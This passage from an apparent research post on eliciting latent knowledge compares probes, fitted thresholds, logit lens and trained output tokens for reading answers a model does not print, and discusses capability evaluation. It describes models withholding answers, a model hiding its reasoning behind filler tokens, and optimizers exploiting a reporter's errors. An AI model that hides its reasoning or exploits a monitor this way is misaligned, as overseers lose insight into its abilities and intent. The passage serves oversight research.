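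A new word's input vector lets people refer to a concept, but the model also needs an output row for that word before it can use it to report the concept. Since an output row works like a linear probe, training a word for "someone has tampered with the camera" is much like training a probe for tampering. It requires examples in which people know whether someone tampered with the camera.

The table shows what each method requires and which readout failures it could bypass or repair. All the methods need access to the model's internals.

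| Method | What else it needs | Readout failure it could address |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Pairs of opposite statements and a way to tell which group is true | An unread direction in vector space, if truth is the most prominent difference left |
| Probe trained on easy questions | Trusted labels for those questions | An unread direction, a late layer that overwrites the answer, or a reversed label |
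| Activation oracle | Many training examples and words for the content | The same failures, unless the oracle has them too |
| Natural language autoencoder | Costly training and words for the content | The same failures, if the answer affects enough of the hidden state |
| Logit lens over filler | Tokens for the content | Overwriting, or intermediate results that the model never prints |
| New token with an output row | Labelled examples of the concept | A missing word or an unread direction |

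None of these methods helps if a fact is in the weights but never reaches the hidden state, which may be what happens when a model has learned a relation in only one direction. In that case, letting the model think before it answers or giving it candidate answers is more promising.

### Does a small correction solve the problem?

Readout failures give some reason for optimism because the correction can be very small. A single constant fixed many of Qwen3-0.6B's errors on logical arguments. A correction that small cannot encode a model of human beliefs, so fitting it cannot turn a truthful score into a human simulator.

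Fitting a threshold can't turn a human simulator into a truthful score. Suppose a model's margin for "the diamond is safe" is 3 when a video looks safe and 1 when it shows a theft. Subtracting 2 corrects the answer for visible thefts. A hidden theft still has a margin of 3, the same as a safe diamond, so no constant can separate them. Earlier training determines whether the margin follows the truth or human opinion on hard cases, and fitting a threshold on easy cases does not reveal which.

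Larger corrections can change what the score responds to, but they need more information about the right answers. Yuchi and colleagues' fine-tuning and Garcia's new output rows needed labelled examples. Even Villuri and colleagues, who set their threshold without labels, relied on knowing that half the conclusions were valid. A sceptic could fairly call all this supervised learning with few parameters.

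Tests on held-out questions address part of this objection. The threshold transferred to new forms of argument, and Mallen and colleagues' probes transferred to harder questions. But the researchers also knew the answers to these questions, so they could check whether the correction had worked. Other corrections failed to transfer. For example, output rows that Garcia trained on one prompt format made counting worse in another. Someone using such a correction on questions that nobody can check would get no warning that it had failed.

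Hard questions also differ from deceptive ones. Mallen and colleagues' hard additions involve larger numbers, but nobody selected them to fool a probe. The vault's system searches for plans that look good, and if it also has to satisfy a reporter, it will tend to find the reporter's mistakes. If the reporter wrongly approves one bad plan in 1,000 and the search considers 100,000 bad plans that look good on camera, about 100 will pass. We therefore can't infer much about the plan the system finally chooses from an error rate measured on ordinary questions.

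Mallen and colleagues note that an ELK method can still be useful without being more accurate than existing sources, if it makes different mistakes. If a model's answer and a probe are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. People could then look more closely at the cases where the two disagree. However, errors are rarely fully independent, and a probe trained on human labels may repeat human mistakes.

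On balance, readout failures make a limited part of ELK easier. They show that reading a simple fact from a model can require little more than a linear map or a better threshold. This is some evidence that translation need not be complicated, but only for facts like counts and comparisons, which people already have words for. Readout failures do not help people choose between a translator and a simulator that agree on every case people can check.

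These failures also make it harder to catch a model that withholds answers. A gap between the answer a probe finds and the answer the model outputs has many innocent explanations, so it is weak evidence of deception without a further test.

### Judging capabilities from outputs alone

A test based on printed answers measures how a model performs with a particular prompt and decoding method. The same model may do much better with a different prompt or decoding method, as DeepSeek V3 did on equations when it had a row of dots before the answer. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

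Even a large number of samples can miss an answer that the model rarely outputs. If each sample has a 0.1% chance of containing the right answer, 1,000 samples will miss it 37% of the time. Yet a million user requests would produce it about 1,000 times. Gekhman and colleagues note that hidden knowledge poses a safety risk because sensitive information could surface unexpectedly.

Written reasoning is an incomplete record too. Brauer and colleagues told Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples with filler. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts, so someone reading the text would see only filler where the reasoning would normally be. In those attempts, its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with dots and to 45.8% with a counting sequence.

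Evaluators can narrow the gap between a model's internal answers and its outputs without fully solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Token probabilities reveal when the model's threshold for choosing an answer is biased. Worked examples, other prompt formats and letting the model reason before it answers reveal some other failures. Fine-tuning on the task takes more work, but evaluators don't need to know which failure is responsible. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, so improvement after a few examples is better evidence of an existing ability than improvement after thousands.

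Probes can make a model look more capable than it is. If a model's hidden states contain a count but its answers don't reflect it, the model cannot use that count to complete a longer task. The hidden ability matters for safety if someone could easily get the model to use it. Anyone with the model's weights and enough labelled examples can try, so for open models the score after fine-tuning is a safer guide to capability than the score from a single prompt.
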